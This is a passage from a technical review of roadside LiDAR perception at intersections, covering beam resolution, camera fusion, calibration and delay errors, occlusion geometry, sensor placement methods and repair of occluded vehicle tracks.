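| BEVFusion | LiDAR and cameras | 86.3% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| UniTR | LiDAR and cameras | 89.7% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Mean of all ten | | 82.9% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

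The mean rose by about 7.4%, or 6 percentage points, from 16 to 64 beams, but by only about 1% from 64 to 128. Ding and colleagues suggest that 64 beams already capture most of the useful shape and that sorting points into voxels discards some of the extra detail.

A difference of one point is also hard to separate from chance. CenterPoint's AP for cars fell from 85.9% with 16 beams to 79.3% with 64, then rose to 90.2% with 128. More beams should not make cars harder to find, so the drop is probably due to chance variation in that training run. The study gives one score per detector and resolution, with no range from repeated training.

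For medium-sized and large vehicles, resolution made little difference within 50 m of the centre of the intersection but a large difference beyond 70 m. A traffic count at the stop line may therefore gain nothing from 128 beams, while a system that has to detect approaching cars early could gain much more than the 1% average.

The benefit of more LiDAR beams for tracking depended on the detector. With BEVFusion, the average position error of the tracks fell by 5.1% from 16 to 64 beams and by another 14.1% from 64 to 128. With Voxel Mamba, a stronger detector that uses only LiDAR, the tracks were almost equally good at 64 and 128 beams.

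### What cameras add to sparse scans

TransFusion-L and BEVFusion process LiDAR data in the same way, but BEVFusion also uses cameras, so comparing them shows roughly what the cameras contribute. BEVFusion scored 3.8 points higher with 16 LiDAR beams, 6.0 with 64 and 4.0 with 128. With 16 beams, BEVFusion scored 86.3%, nearly matching TransFusion-L's 86.6% with 64 beams. With 64 beams, BEVFusion scored higher than TransFusion-L did with 128.

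Cameras therefore partly made up for sparse LiDAR, but they did not help most where it was sparsest. Using a better LiDAR detector can also help as much as adding a camera. LION, which uses no images, beat BEVFusion at every resolution. With 16 beams, the best system with cameras was only 1.6 points ahead of LION.

The case for cameras is stronger at long range. Beyond 70 m, the LiDAR-only detector's score fell by 37%, while the combined detector's fell by 20%. A distant car with very few LiDAR returns may still cover enough pixels to be recognizable in a camera image.

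Ding and colleagues also tested how the cameras help. BEVFusion scored 93.1% when they trained it in the normal way, and 89.4% when its LiDAR part learned only from LiDAR data. TransFusion-L scored 89.1%, so most of BEVFusion's gain came from training the LiDAR and camera parts together. An agency that adds cameras to an existing LiDAR site would probably have to retrain the LiDAR network to get the full benefit.

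The cameras also add computing time. On a powerful graphics card, BEVFusion took 64 to 93 milliseconds per scan and TransFusion-L took 19 to 31. UniTR took at least 128 milliseconds, too slow to keep up with ten scans a second.

### Combining the two corners

Ding and colleagues also used the two corners to compare early, intermediate and late fusion, all built on PointPillars. All three did better than a single corner, though late fusion added little. Intermediate fusion did best in most cases, and its advantage was clearest with 64 beams. Early fusion worked well with dense scans but lost more of its accuracy with sparse ones.

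With 16 beams, every method performed clearly worse, and adding the sensor at the second corner could not restore the missing shape. At 40 m, beams 2° apart leave gaps about as tall as a car, so a second sensor with the same spacing may add only one row of points, or none. Fusion can still fill in a side of the car that is hidden from one sensor.

The comparison does not settle which fusion method is best in general. Early fusion did much better than late fusion in DAIR-V2X, which combines a dense roadside sensor with a sparser one on a car. Intermediate fusion did best in Arizona, where both sensors were stationary and the same model.

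### A detector trained for a different sensor

All the results so far come from detectors trained and tested at the same resolution. An agency that replaces an old LiDAR may keep the old software, so Ding and colleagues also ran Voxel Mamba on scans from sensors it had not been trained for:

| Training scans | Test scans | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 beams | 64 beams | 4.6% |
| 128 beams | 16 beams | 40% |
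| 16 beams | Higher resolution | 40% |

The last row of the table matters most for sensor upgrades. A denser sensor gives the detector more information about every car, but a network trained on a few widely spaced rows of points can fail when the rows are close together. Because the intersection and its traffic stayed the same in Arizona, this result supports the explanation suggested for the failures in New Jersey and Riverside, where the beam pattern was unfamiliar to detectors trained on data from car-mounted LiDAR.

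The test only partly isolates the effect of beam count. The 64- and 128-beam sensors come from the same manufacturer and have the same vertical field of view, and switching from 128 to 64 beams caused little loss. Both 40% losses involve the 16-beam sensor, which comes from another manufacturer, has a narrower field of view and sits lower on the pole. Ding and colleagues calculated that it still covers 95% of the same ground, but other differences, such as how it measures brightness, may have contributed to the losses.

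Adding cameras made the mismatch worse. BEVFusion lost considerable accuracy but remained somewhat usable. UniTR, the best detector with 16 beams, sometimes fell to an mAP of almost zero, whether the new sensor was denser or sparser. Ding and colleagues attribute this to UniTR's reliance on LiDAR points to position image features. The network could no longer locate the cars, even though the cameras were unchanged and still showed every one.

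*RESOLVE* shows that simply thinning dense scans in software is an unreliable way to produce sparse training data. Real 16-beam sensors gave an AP of 0.89 for bicycles between 50 and 70 m, while 128-beam scans thinned to 16 beams gave 0.24. When Ding and colleagues thinned 128 beams to 64, the thinned scans instead scored higher than real ones within 70 m.

Beam spacing may explain part of the first result. The 128-beam sensor spreads its beams over 45°, so keeping every eighth one leaves gaps of about 2.8°. The real 16-beam sensor covers 30°, with gaps of about 2°, so it puts more beams on a target at the same distance. An agency that changes its sensor would be safer if it recorded and labelled some scans from the new one.

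### The limit of a single site

Every scan in *RESOLVE* comes from one intersection, so the detectors were trained and tested with the same background, lanes and sensor positions. The paper splits the data 7:2:1 into training, validation and test sets but does not report whether it kept each sequence within a single set. The 95% scores are therefore a poor guide to accuracy at other sites.

The comparison between resolutions is more robust because all the detectors had the same advantage, but the differences could change at another site. A wide intersection with fast approaches would have more vehicles beyond 70 m, where extra beams help most. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to add more intersections.

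Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) recorded the *UrbanIng-V2X* dataset at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, using two connected cars and up to three sensor poles at each. They note that earlier real-world datasets of this kind typically cover only one intersection or one vehicle, so detectors can overfit and score misleadingly high on similar layouts and traffic. With a single roadside sensor, Xia and colleagues found a large drop in detection performance at new intersections, so an agency that combines several sensors should also test its detector at each new site.

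### Errors in position and time

Fusion has to place every measurement in one set of coordinates at one moment. Four kinds of error can interfere with this.

**Calibration drift.** The software needs the exact position and direction of every sensor. If a direction is wrong by an angle Δθ, a vehicle at range r appears in the wrong place by about:

e = r·tan(Δθ)

A 0.5° error in a sensor's orientation displaces a car at 60 m by about 0.5 m, which is more than the 0.3 m a car's box can shift sideways and still pass a 70% overlap test. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues calibrated their sensors using a cone with a reflective marker, whose position they measured to within 2 cm. But a pole can twist or settle afterwards, and maintenance can knock a sensor out of line. Early fusion then merges two misaligned outlines of each car, and late fusion may report one car as two.

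The sensors in Ingolstadt and Arizona synchronize their clocks to a common reference. If one clock is 50 milliseconds behind, a car moving at 15 m/s appears 0.75 m out of place. The receiver cannot easily detect this error because the time stamps look normal.

Even with perfectly synchronized clocks, two spinning LiDARs can measure the same car at different times, because each scans the scene gradually as it rotates. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues estimate that this causes an error of up to 0.7 m at 50 km/h with sensors that complete 20 scans a second. At 10 scans a second, the maximum would be about 1.4 m.

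**Delay.** Detection and transmission take time, so a message describes the past. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a delay of 200 milliseconds misplaces a vehicle by:

15 m/s × 0.2 s = 3 m

If a 4.5 m long car has moved 3 m, its old and new boxes share 1.5 m of length and together cover 7.5 m. The IoU is therefore 0.2, and the car counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5. In late fusion with a 3 m matching limit, such as the one in Munich, a slightly faster car's old and new boxes would not be matched, so the car would appear twice.

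**The vehicle's own position.** A car that receives roadside detections has to work out where they are relative to itself. If its estimate of its own position is 1 m off, every roadside detection shifts by 1 m. A heading error shifts distant objects more than near ones, and an error of 1° shifts an object 50 m away by 0.9 m.

### Correcting for delay

If the message includes the time of the scan, τ, the receiver can estimate how far each vehicle has moved by the present time, t:

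x(t) = x(τ) + v·(t − τ)

Here x is the position and v the velocity. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing each roadside scan with an earlier one. The AP of late fusion fell from 41.9% to 40.2% with roadside scans 100 milliseconds older, and to 35.3% with scans 200 milliseconds older. The correction raised these scores to 40.8% and 36.7%, recovering about a third of the first loss and a fifth of the second.

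The main weakness is probably the velocity estimate, which comes from comparing positions in two successive scans 0.1 s apart. If the two positions are off by 0.2 m in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by 4 m/s. Correcting for a 0.2 s delay then adds 0.8 m to the 0.2 m error in the latest position, for a total error of 1 m. Delay also affects early fusion, but raw points have no velocity until a detector has found the vehicles. Early fusion's AP fell from 50.0% to 47.5% when the scans were 0.1 s older.

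Saravanan, Jammula and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation*, used lane maps to improve the prediction. Their system, tested in the CARLA simulator, works as follows:

1. A roadside camera detects vehicles five times a second, which takes 80 to 120 milliseconds per image.
2. The receiving car tracks these vehicles and predicts their paths along the lanes for the next 300 milliseconds, in steps of 10.
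3. It picks the predicted position that matches the age of the message.
4. It adds a second predicted position before the next message arrives, so that the output keeps pace with its own LiDAR.

In the test, a vehicle ran a red light while another blocked the automated car's view. The correction reduced the root-mean-square position error of the roadside detections from 3.32 to 2.52 m and raised the average IoU from 0.21 to 0.34. Fusion with the car's own LiDAR reduced the error to 2.48 m. The car first detected the vehicle running the red light at 76.0 m, compared with 21.6 m using only its own sensors.

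The longer warning distance is useful even with a position error of 2.5 m, but that error is too large to tell whether two cars will collide or narrowly miss each other. Saravanan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the camera method, so a roadside LiDAR might do better. The sideways error also rose slightly with the correction. The test covered one staged scenario with a fixed transmission delay of 10 milliseconds, whereas real radio delays vary.

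Tian, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DATA*, corrected for delay in LiDAR feature maps. The sending computer compares the maps from its two latest scans, estimates how the features in each cell are moving, and predicts a slightly later map. The receiver then shifts the features further according to the measured delay. With a 500-millisecond delay, the system kept an AP of 75.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 2.6 points above earlier methods.

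Among other recent networks, *CoDynTrust* (2025) gives less weight to features it rates as unreliable, and *EgoRefine* (2026) uses the receiving car's current data to guide the prediction. *ViCo3D* (2026), another new fusion method, leaves transmission delay and clock offsets to future work.

### When position matters more than delay

In *CoMET* (November 2026), Sun, Huang and Cao compared the effects of delay and position error on the paired car and roadside scans of V2X-Seq. They used only information a car would have at the time, including its own imperfect position estimate. The table gives AP for vehicle footprints at an IoU threshold of 0.7. All fusion results use late fusion.

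| Data and positions | No added delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Car only | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| With roadside boxes, live positions | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| With roadside boxes, CoMET correction | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| With roadside boxes, the dataset's own corrections | 70.6% | 68.3% |

With live positions, the roadside boxes improved the score by only one point. The dataset's own corrections, made afterwards using human labels, improved it by about 7.4 points, averaged over four delays. With good positions, a 400-millisecond delay lowered the score by about two points. The intermediate fusion networks tested also gained less than one point with live positions. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, they gained up to 7 points, so they were finding hidden vehicles but placing them inaccurately.

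The small effect of delay was measured after the software had moved each box forward according to its estimated speed. It is also an average that includes slow and stopped vehicles, whose positions change little or not at all during the delay. A fast car about to cross an intersection could still be badly out of place.

CoMET exploits the fact that an error in the relative position shifts all the roadside boxes in a message together:

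1. Move the roadside boxes forward to the present and convert them into the car's coordinates.
2. Pair them with the car's own detections. Two boxes form a pair if each is the other's nearest neighbour and they are no more than 2.5 m apart.
3. Calculate the average shift z between the paired boxes.
4. Update a running estimate δ of the shared error: δ_new = δ_old + k·(z − δ_old).
5. Shift all the roadside boxes by the new estimate, including those of vehicles that the car cannot see.

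The weight k depends on how uncertain the old estimate is and how many pairs there are:

k = p/(p + r²/n)

Here p is the variance of the old estimate, r is the typical error of one pair (0.6 m) and n is the number of pairs. More pairs give the new measurement more weight. When a message has no pairs, as in 38% of cases, the software keeps the old estimate and p grows until a pair appears.

Averaged over the four delays, the correction raised AP by 3.5 points. Comparing the vehicles that both sides detect, using only the current message, gave 2.9 points, and tracking the error over time added the other 0.6.

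Sun and colleagues also found faults in the dataset's corrections. In 28% of the validation messages the correction is exactly zero, nearly always because no vehicle had labels from both sides, so nobody could estimate the error. The other corrections all lie between −1.1 and +0.66 m in either direction, even where the labels show a larger shift. The benchmark uses these corrections to place vehicles that only the roadside sensor could see, so it can mark a correctly placed box as wrong. When Sun and colleagues adjusted the labels in two ways, CoMET's advantage over live positions grew to about 4 points.

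CoMET corrects a shift but not a rotation, so a heading error would still displace distant vehicles more than near ones. It also cannot recover from a large initial position error. If a car's first position estimate is 3 m off, its own detections are too far from the matching roadside boxes to be paired with them, and the vehicles detected from the roadside stay in the wrong place.

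## Blind zones, long occlusions and where to mount the sensor

Combining sensors helps only if at least one of them has a line of sight to the vehicle. Buildings, trees and poles block some parts of a road permanently, while trucks and buses block others for a few seconds at a time. Engineers can reduce both kinds of blind zone by choosing the right pole and height for the sensor.

### Fixed and moving blind zones

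An installer can map fixed blind zones from scans of the empty road. If every pulse in one direction stops at a wall 20 m away, the sensor will never detect a vehicle behind that wall. Even a pole 0.3 m wide, if it is 3 m from the sensor, blocks a wedge of about 6°, which is 4 m wide at a distance of 40 m, nearly the length of a car. Trees make the map less reliable because they block more when in leaf.

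Moving blind zones depend on the traffic, so engineers can only estimate how often these zones cover each part of the road. Zhao and colleagues made such estimates by simulating a freeway with different shares of trucks. The share of undetectable vehicles rose unevenly, with a jump when trucks went from 25% to 30% of the traffic.

### The shadow behind a truck

Suppose a LiDAR at height H stands beside the road, and the far side of a truck of height h is at distance d, measured straight across the road. The lowest pulse that clears the truck drops by H − h over the distance d. At distance x, its height is:

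z(x) = H − (H − h)·x/d

A car of height c is completely hidden if its whole roof lies below this line. Setting z equal to c gives the length of the shadow behind the truck:

s = d·(h − c)/(H − h)

If the sensor is no higher than the truck, pulses that pass over the truck never reach the road behind it, so the shadow extends indefinitely.

The vehicle sizes in the freeway simulation give a worked example. The lanes are 3.66 m wide, the trucks are 2.6 m wide and 2.6 m high, and the cars are 1.8 m wide and 1.6 m high. If a truck and a car drive side by side in the middle of their lanes, the car's near side is 1.5 m beyond the truck and its far side 3.3 m beyond. With the sensor 5 m up and the truck's far side 10 m away, the shadow is:

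s = 10 × (2.6 − 1.6)/(5 − 2.6) ≈ 4.2 m

The car is therefore completely hidden. Many trailers are much taller than 2.6 m, so the table also gives the shadow behind a truck 4 m high.

| Sensor height | Shadow behind a 2.6 m truck | Shadow behind a 4 m truck |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | No end | No end |
| 5 m | 4.2 m | 24 m |
| 7 m | 2.3 m | 8 m |
| 10 m | 1.4 m | 4 m |

Behind the lower truck, a 7 m mount exposes about a metre of the car's roof, and a 10 m mount exposes all of it. Behind the 4 m truck, the car is still completely hidden from a 10 m mount. The shadow's length is also proportional to d, so a truck twice as far away casts a shadow twice as long.

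The formula treats the truck as a solid block. Some pulses may pass under a real trailer, and a car slightly ahead of or behind the truck may be visible past the end. If one vehicle is overtaking the other, the car may be hidden for only a second or two, but in a queue at a red light it can stay hidden until the signal changes. A second sensor on the opposite side of the road would detect the car in most of these cases.

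Raising the sensor has a cost, because it enlarges the blind zone around the pole. If the steepest beam points down at an angle φ, it reaches the roof of a car only beyond:

r = (H − c)/tan φ

A general-purpose 16-beam sensor has its lowest beam 15° below the horizontal. Mounted 5 m above the road, it misses any 1.6 m tall car within about 12.7 m of the pole. A roadside model with beams down to 37° reduces this distance to 4.5 m.

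### Why widely spaced beams make occlusion worse

A LiDAR sensor can miss a road user in its line of sight if no beam hits them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards application of LiDAR sensor to traffic detection*, calculated occlusion beam by beam and tested sensors in a parking lot, using whiteboards in place of road users. They required at least two beams to hit a target.

Their results for a 16-beam sensor mounted 2 m up show how much the beam spacing matters. On an empty road, at least two beams hit a target 1.5 m tall between 3 and 22 m and again between 29 and 38 m. Between 22 and 29 m, only one does. With an obstruction 1.5 m tall at 10 m, two beams no longer hit the target anywhere beyond 9 m. As the shadow formula predicts, the obstruction does not completely hide a target of the same height, but only one of the sensor's downward beams clears the obstruction.

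Raising the sensor by half a metre, to 2.5 m, lets a second beam pass over the obstruction and restores detection between 20 and 28 m.

Zhao and colleagues then searched for the best height and tilt for a sensor in the median of a six-lane highway. They tried heights from 1.8 to 3.0 m in steps of 0.1 m, and tilts in steps of 0.5°. For each combination, they added up the area of road where enough beams would hit a vehicle 1.8 m tall. The best position for the 16-beam sensor was level at 2.4 m, and the best height for a 32-beam sensor was 1.8 m.

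This search maximised coverage of an empty road, so it did not penalise mounting the sensor lower than the top of a truck. The later freeway simulation mounted all its sensors at 2.4 m, and its trucks were 2.6 m high. Each truck therefore blocked the view behind it at any distance, which probably explains much of the rise in hidden vehicles as the share of trucks increased. A similar search with realistic traffic might well have favoured a higher mount.

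### Choosing positions for several sensors

An intersection may have a dozen or more poles that could hold a LiDAR. Researchers usually compare these positions in a simulator, because installing sensors on every pole, labeling the scans, and training and testing a detector would be too expensive. They need a way to score each layout, a way to search the possible layouts, and assumptions about the traffic.

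The simplest score is coverage. *Point cloud-based optimization of roadside LiDAR placement at constructed highways* (2022) looked for the smallest number of sensors that together cover a whole stretch of road. Problems of this kind have a standard form:

minimise Σ xⱼ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼ·xⱼ ≥ 1 for every part i of the road

Here xⱼ is 1 if position j gets a sensor and 0 otherwise, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if a sensor there covers part i of the road. The method takes its road layout from scans of real highways, so it can include fixed obstacles. But the condition requires only one sensor to cover each part, and a passing truck can block that sensor's view.

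Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the Placement of Roadside LiDARs for Autonomous Driving*, instead tried to maximise detection accuracy with a fixed number of sensors. They built ten scenes in the CARLA simulator, each with at least 15 candidate positions, mostly street lights and traffic lights, and at least 50 vehicles in dense traffic. Their method works as follows:

1. Record scans from every candidate position, and remove the vehicles to get an empty scene.
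2. Use a neural network to predict, for each spot on the road, how confident a detector would be if a vehicle were there. Add up these values to get the score k.
3. Choose the position with the highest score.
4. Add each remaining position p in turn to the chosen set S, and calculate the gain g = k(S with p) − k(S).
5. Keep the position with the largest gain, and repeat until all the sensors have a place.

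This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best next step and never reconsiders an earlier one. With 15 positions and three sensors, it scores 42 layouts instead of all 455. It took less than 10 seconds, whereas testing a detector on every combination took more than 11 hours for two sensors and 46 hours for three. However, a greedy search can miss the best layout, because the best pair of positions may not include the best single one. For example, a sensor in the middle of the scene may score highest alone, but two at opposite corners may work better together.

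The table gives the AP for two sensors at two IoU thresholds. The random figures are averages of three draws, and the last row comes from testing every pair.

| Positions | Early fusion, 0.5 | Early fusion, 0.7 | Late fusion, 0.5 | Late fusion, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64% | 54% | 31% | 22% |
| Greedy search | 78% | 56% | 56% | 31% |
| Best pair | 82% | 72% | 61% | 43% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the greedy search came within 4 or 5 points of the best pair. At 0.7 with early fusion, it was only 2 points better than random and 16 points below the best. Jiang and colleagues' description of the greedy result as close to the upper bound therefore holds only for the more lenient thresholds. The search found positions from which a detector notices vehicles, but not always positions from which it locates them accurately.

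In a further test with intermediate fusion, each extra sensor helped less than the one before at the 0.5 threshold, with one to five sensors reaching 38%, 69%, 81%, 88% and 90%. The fifth sensor added 2 points at 0.5 but 9 at 0.7, so the right number of sensors depends on how accurate the positions need to be.

The scoring network learned only from spots where a trained detector's confidence was above 0.2. A vehicle completely hidden behind a truck would normally score below that, so the network learned nothing from it. It may therefore overrate sensor positions where trucks often block the view.

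### Adding realistic traffic

In 2025, Jiang, Javanmardi and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Roadside LiDAR Deployment*, criticised the greedy method for ignoring traffic patterns. They simulated an intersection in Shinjuku, Tokyo, with 50 vehicles moving around the map, and divided the space above the road into small blocks. Over 5,000 moments, they recorded the share of the time, p, that something occupied each block. They then calculated the block's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is whether the block is occupied:

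H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A block that is always empty has an entropy of zero, one that is occupied 10% of the time has 0.47, and one that is occupied half the time has 1. The score for a sensor position multiplies each block's entropy by the number of beams n that cross it, up to a limit γ, and adds up the results:

E = Σ H·min(γ, n)

Beams through busy lanes therefore count more toward the score than beams over the pavement. The limit γ prevents a position from scoring well just because many beams pass through the same few blocks. In the simulator, this score correlated strongly with a detector's AP.

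The beams in this calculation come from a scan of the empty road, so they stop at buildings but pass through traffic. A beam that crosses a near lane and then a far one counts fully for both, although a truck in the near lane would keep it from reaching the far one. The score combines fixed blind zones with traffic density but leaves out the moving blind zones behind vehicles.

He, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Perception Entropy Metric for Optimizing Vehicle Perception with LiDAR Deployment*, used a score that can include them. Their simulator takes vehicle positions from traffic software or recorded trajectories and calculates where each beam lands. It then divides the top, side and front of every vehicle into small squares, finds the share P of squares that contain a point, and calculates:

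E = −Σ P·log₂ P, summed over the three views

With 5 cm squares, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high has 1,080 squares, so 26 returns would fill at most 2.4% of them. Vehicles with too little coverage count as missed and incur a penalty, so a sensor position can't score well by collecting thousands of points on a few nearby vehicles while others stay hidden.

The search uses a particle swarm to choose the sensor's position and tilt. It repeatedly adjusts many trial layouts, moving each one towards its own best settings so far and the best settings found across all the layouts.

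The search can also include the number and angles of the beams. In *A Joint Optimization of Beam Distribution and Deployment for Roadside LiDAR Systems* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the same group chose the beam angles together with the position, because existing sensor designs had failed to cover vehicles evenly. An agency that buys a standard sensor cannot change its beam angles, so for now this method is mainly useful to manufacturers. *Virtual-real-fusion simulation framework* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues) addressed fixed and moving occlusion together by combining simulated traffic with point clouds of real roads.

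### Have the gains appeared on real roads?

Most of the reported gains come from simulators. In *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) raised AP by 15% over a conventional layout. A conventional layout is a harder baseline to beat than random positions, which no engineer would use, but this result was also simulated.

Jiang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method and the earlier ones they cite were tested only in simulation. They argue that real tests are infeasible because traffic and other conditions would have to be the same for every layout. That problem applies to a test that moves one sensor from pole to pole, but a team could instead put sensors on several poles at once, record the same traffic from all of them, and compare subsets of the recordings. Ding and colleagues' installation in Arizona,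 which has matching sensors at two corners, shows that such recordings are possible on a small scale.

He and colleagues provide the main evidence from outside a simulator. In field experiments with 16-, 32- and 80-beam sensors, their optimised layouts performed better than a baseline layout, and recall with the 32-beam sensor rose by 25%. This supports adjusting position and tilt, but the size of the gain depends on how good the baseline was, and the result does not show that the search found the best layout. They also found a correlation above 0.98 between the score and detection performance, but they tested this on KITTI scans from a sensor on a car.

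An agency can reasonably use these methods to rule out poor positions. It should be more cautious about a predicted difference of a few points between two good positions, especially if the simulated traffic has fewer trucks than the real road.

### Following a vehicle through a full occlusion

Even a well-placed sensor will sometimes lose a car behind a bus. If the car was visible beforehand, software can try to work out where it went, but a basic tracker soon drops the car and gives it a new identity when it reappears.

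Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Trajectory Repair Under Full Occlusion and Limited Datapoints with Roadside LiDAR*, repaired such broken tracks after recording. They mounted a 32-beam LiDAR on a signal pole at a busy intersection in Lubbock, Texas, and recorded the afternoon peak. Their method uses the vehicles around the hidden one:

1. Track the vehicles with a standard tracker, and use a lane map to assign each one to a lane.
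2. In every scan, list the vehicles in each lane in order and measure the distance between neighbours.
3. If a distance suddenly grows too much, conclude that a vehicle between the two has disappeared from view.
4. Link the missing vehicle to the new identity it receives when it reappears.
5. Take the vehicle's size from its most complete scan, and use that box to correct its position in scans with few points.
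6. Fill in the missing positions along the lane.

The test in the third step compares the distance D between neighbours with its value in the previous scan:

D_new > D_old + v·t + γ

Here v is the speed of the faster neighbour, t is the 0.1 s between scans, and γ is a 0.5 m allowance for position errors. Suppose three cars are driving at 10 m/s with their centres 8 m apart. The software reacts when the distance from the first car to the next one behind it exceeds 9.5 m. If the middle car disappears, that distance jumps to 16 m.

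The table compares the share of broken tracks rejoined by this method and by two earlier ones, the 2019 tracker from Reno and a 2021 method by Song and colleagues.

| Gap in the track | Number of gaps | Reno tracker | Song and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 s, straight road | 92 | 43% | 84% | 95% |
| Under 0.5 s, curved road | 56 | No result | 63% | 82% |
| Over 1 s, straight road | 45 | 22% | 64% | 91% |
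| Over 1 s, curved road | 33 | No result | 30% | 82% |

The new method rejoined vehicle tracks across 68 of the 78 long gaps. Its advantage was largest on curves, where the 2021 method searches an area that can include vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The 2021 method also stops searching after 1.5 s.

These percentages cover only tracks that the software detected on both sides of a gap. A car that stays hidden behind a truck from the moment it enters the sensor's range has no earlier track to rejoin. The distance test also needs a neighbour in the same lane, so it cannot be used for a lone car. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the method joined tracks from two different vehicles.

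### Guessing what the hidden vehicle did

Luo and colleagues also report no error for the positions they filled in. Their method assumes that the vehicle stayed in its lane and moved at a constant speed between the last position before the gap, x_m in scan m, and the first one after it, x_n in scan n:

xᵢ = x_m + (i − m)/(n − m)·(x_n − x_m)

If the vehicle brakes at a constant rate a throughout a gap of T seconds, the error in the filled-in position peaks at a·T²/8 halfway through the gap. A car that brakes from 10 m/s to a stop in 2 s behind a bus has a = 5 m/s², so the largest error is 2.5 m. With a 1 s gap and the same braking rate, it is about 0.6 m.

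These errors are tolerable in a traffic count, but they are a problem for studies of near misses, which Luo and colleagues suggest as a use for the method. In the example, the repaired track shows the car moving at a steady 5 m/s for the whole gap and then standing still, so it omits the hard braking that might have revealed a near miss.

The assumption that vehicles stay in their lanes can also fail, and the method cannot detect a lane change that happens while a vehicle is out of view. Luo and colleagues consider lane changes rare in heavy traffic because the spaces between vehicles are small. Turning vehicles are harder to track, since a car that disappears at the start of a turn may have several possible paths.

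A live warning system cannot wait for the vehicle to reappear. If it extrapolates the car's position by holding its last speed constant, the error at the end of the gap is a·T²/2, four times the largest error of the repaired track. In the same example, the system would place the stopped car 10 m too far ahead.

For warnings, it may be safer to report that an area is out of view than to guess a hidden vehicle's exact position. Once the software has a box around the truck, it can use the shadow formula to work out which parts of the road the truck hides from the sensor. A car waiting to turn would then receive a message that the lane behind the truck is unobserved, instead of a map that shows it as empty.

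## How distance and beam layout thin out the returns from a vehicle

A car in full view of a LiDAR can still go undetected if too few beams hit it. The number that hit it also depends on the car's distance, the sensor's height and the angles between the beams, so the beam count on a data sheet is a poor guide. Cui and colleagues built *MR-LiDAR* to separate these factors by sending the same few targets past four different sensors on the same road.

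### Four sensors on a campus road

The team tested on a straight 200 m stretch of road at Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu, China. They mounted sensors with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams in turn on the same bracket, 1.5 m above the ground. A car, an SUV, an e-bike and a bicycle each travelled past at 10 km/h, from 80 m on one side of the sensor to 80 m on the other, moving only about 0.26 m between scans.

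The car and the SUV made passes by day and at night, while the e-bike and bicycle made passes only by day. In some passes, the car drove behind a parked vehicle, and annotators used drone video to place its bounding box when the LiDAR lost it. The main dataset has 32 recordings and 10,497 labelled scans, with one target in each scan.

The sensors took turns, so they recorded separate passes of the car. Annotators labelled each sensor's scans independently, and the centres of the car's boxes at the same point along the road differed by a median of 0.18 m between sensors. Some of that difference may be real, since no driver repeats a path exactly. Whatever the cause, a difference of 0.1 m between two sensors' position errors means little in this test.

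### Counting only the beams that reach the target

A beam can hit a target only if its vertical angle falls between the target's top and bottom. For a sensor at height H and a car of height c at distance r, the useful angles below the horizon run from

atan((H − c)/r) to atan(H/r)

The effective beam count is the number of beams within the vertical angle that a vehicle spans as seen from the sensor. With the sensor at 1.5 m, level with the roof of a typical car, this angle extends down from the horizon and is 4.3° at 20 m, 2.1° at 40 m and 1.1° at 80 m.

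The last two columns of the table come from Cui and colleagues. The columns for 16 and 32 beams are estimates based on the measured gaps between beams, about 2° and 1° respectively.

| Distance to car | 16 beams | 32 beams | 80 beams, evenly spaced | 80 beams, as built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | about 2 | about 4 | 14 | 43 |
| 40 m | about 1 | about 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 80 m | 0 or 1 | about 1 | 4 | 10 |

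The evenly spaced 80-beam sensor is hypothetical. Cui and colleagues calculated its figures by spreading 80 beams over the real sensor's 25° vertical field of view, about 0.32° apart. The real sensor has 50 beams in the 5° just below the horizon, with gaps of about 0.1°, and leaves gaps of more than 5° elsewhere. Even spacing would therefore put only about a third as many beams on a car at 20 or 40 m.

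The beam layout also explains why the 80- and 128-beam sensors perform similarly. Each has 77 beams below the horizon. Cui and colleagues paired these beams in order and found that the angles in each pair differed by at most 0.07°. The 128-beam sensor's other 51 beams point above the horizon, so they can't hit a car on a level road unless the car is taller than the sensor's mount.

### Distance, darkness and speed

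The number of returns fell with distance for every sensor. With 16 beams, the car usually had to be within about 20 m to return the 40 points that annotators needed. With 128 beams, it still returned that many beyond 80 m. Two-wheelers reflect far fewer pulses, and a bicycle at 20 m returned about as many points as a car or SUV at 40 m.

Darkness made almost no difference to the number of points returned from a vehicle, which is expected because LiDAR supplies its own light. Cui and colleagues paired day and night scans taken within 0.15 m of the same position. The median ratio of daytime to night-time points was between 0.98 and 1.04 for all eight combinations of sensor and vehicle.

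They also tested speed, using the 128-beam sensor and a car at 10, 30 and 50 km/h. The point counts at each position were much the same at all three speeds, and the returns always spanned about 88% of the car's true length. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m during a full turn of the sensor, but the beams sweep across it in a small part of that turn. Side-on at 20 m, a 4.5 m car takes up about 13° of the circle, which the sensor covers in under 4 milliseconds while the car moves 5 cm. Higher speed does reduce the number of scans in which the car is in range.

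### Detection results for cars

Cui and colleagues trained CenterPoint and SECOND separately for each sensor and scored both with the 2 m limit on centre distance. The table gives recall for cars, with CenterPoint before the slash and SECOND after it. A dash means no results.

| Beams | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 89% / 85% | 17% / 5% | – | – |
| 32 | 87% / 89% | 79% / 83% | 67% / 83% | – |
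| 80 | 88% / 93% | 90% / 95% | 93% / 98% | 90% / 89% |
| 128 | 90% / 90% | 90% / 91% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 97% |

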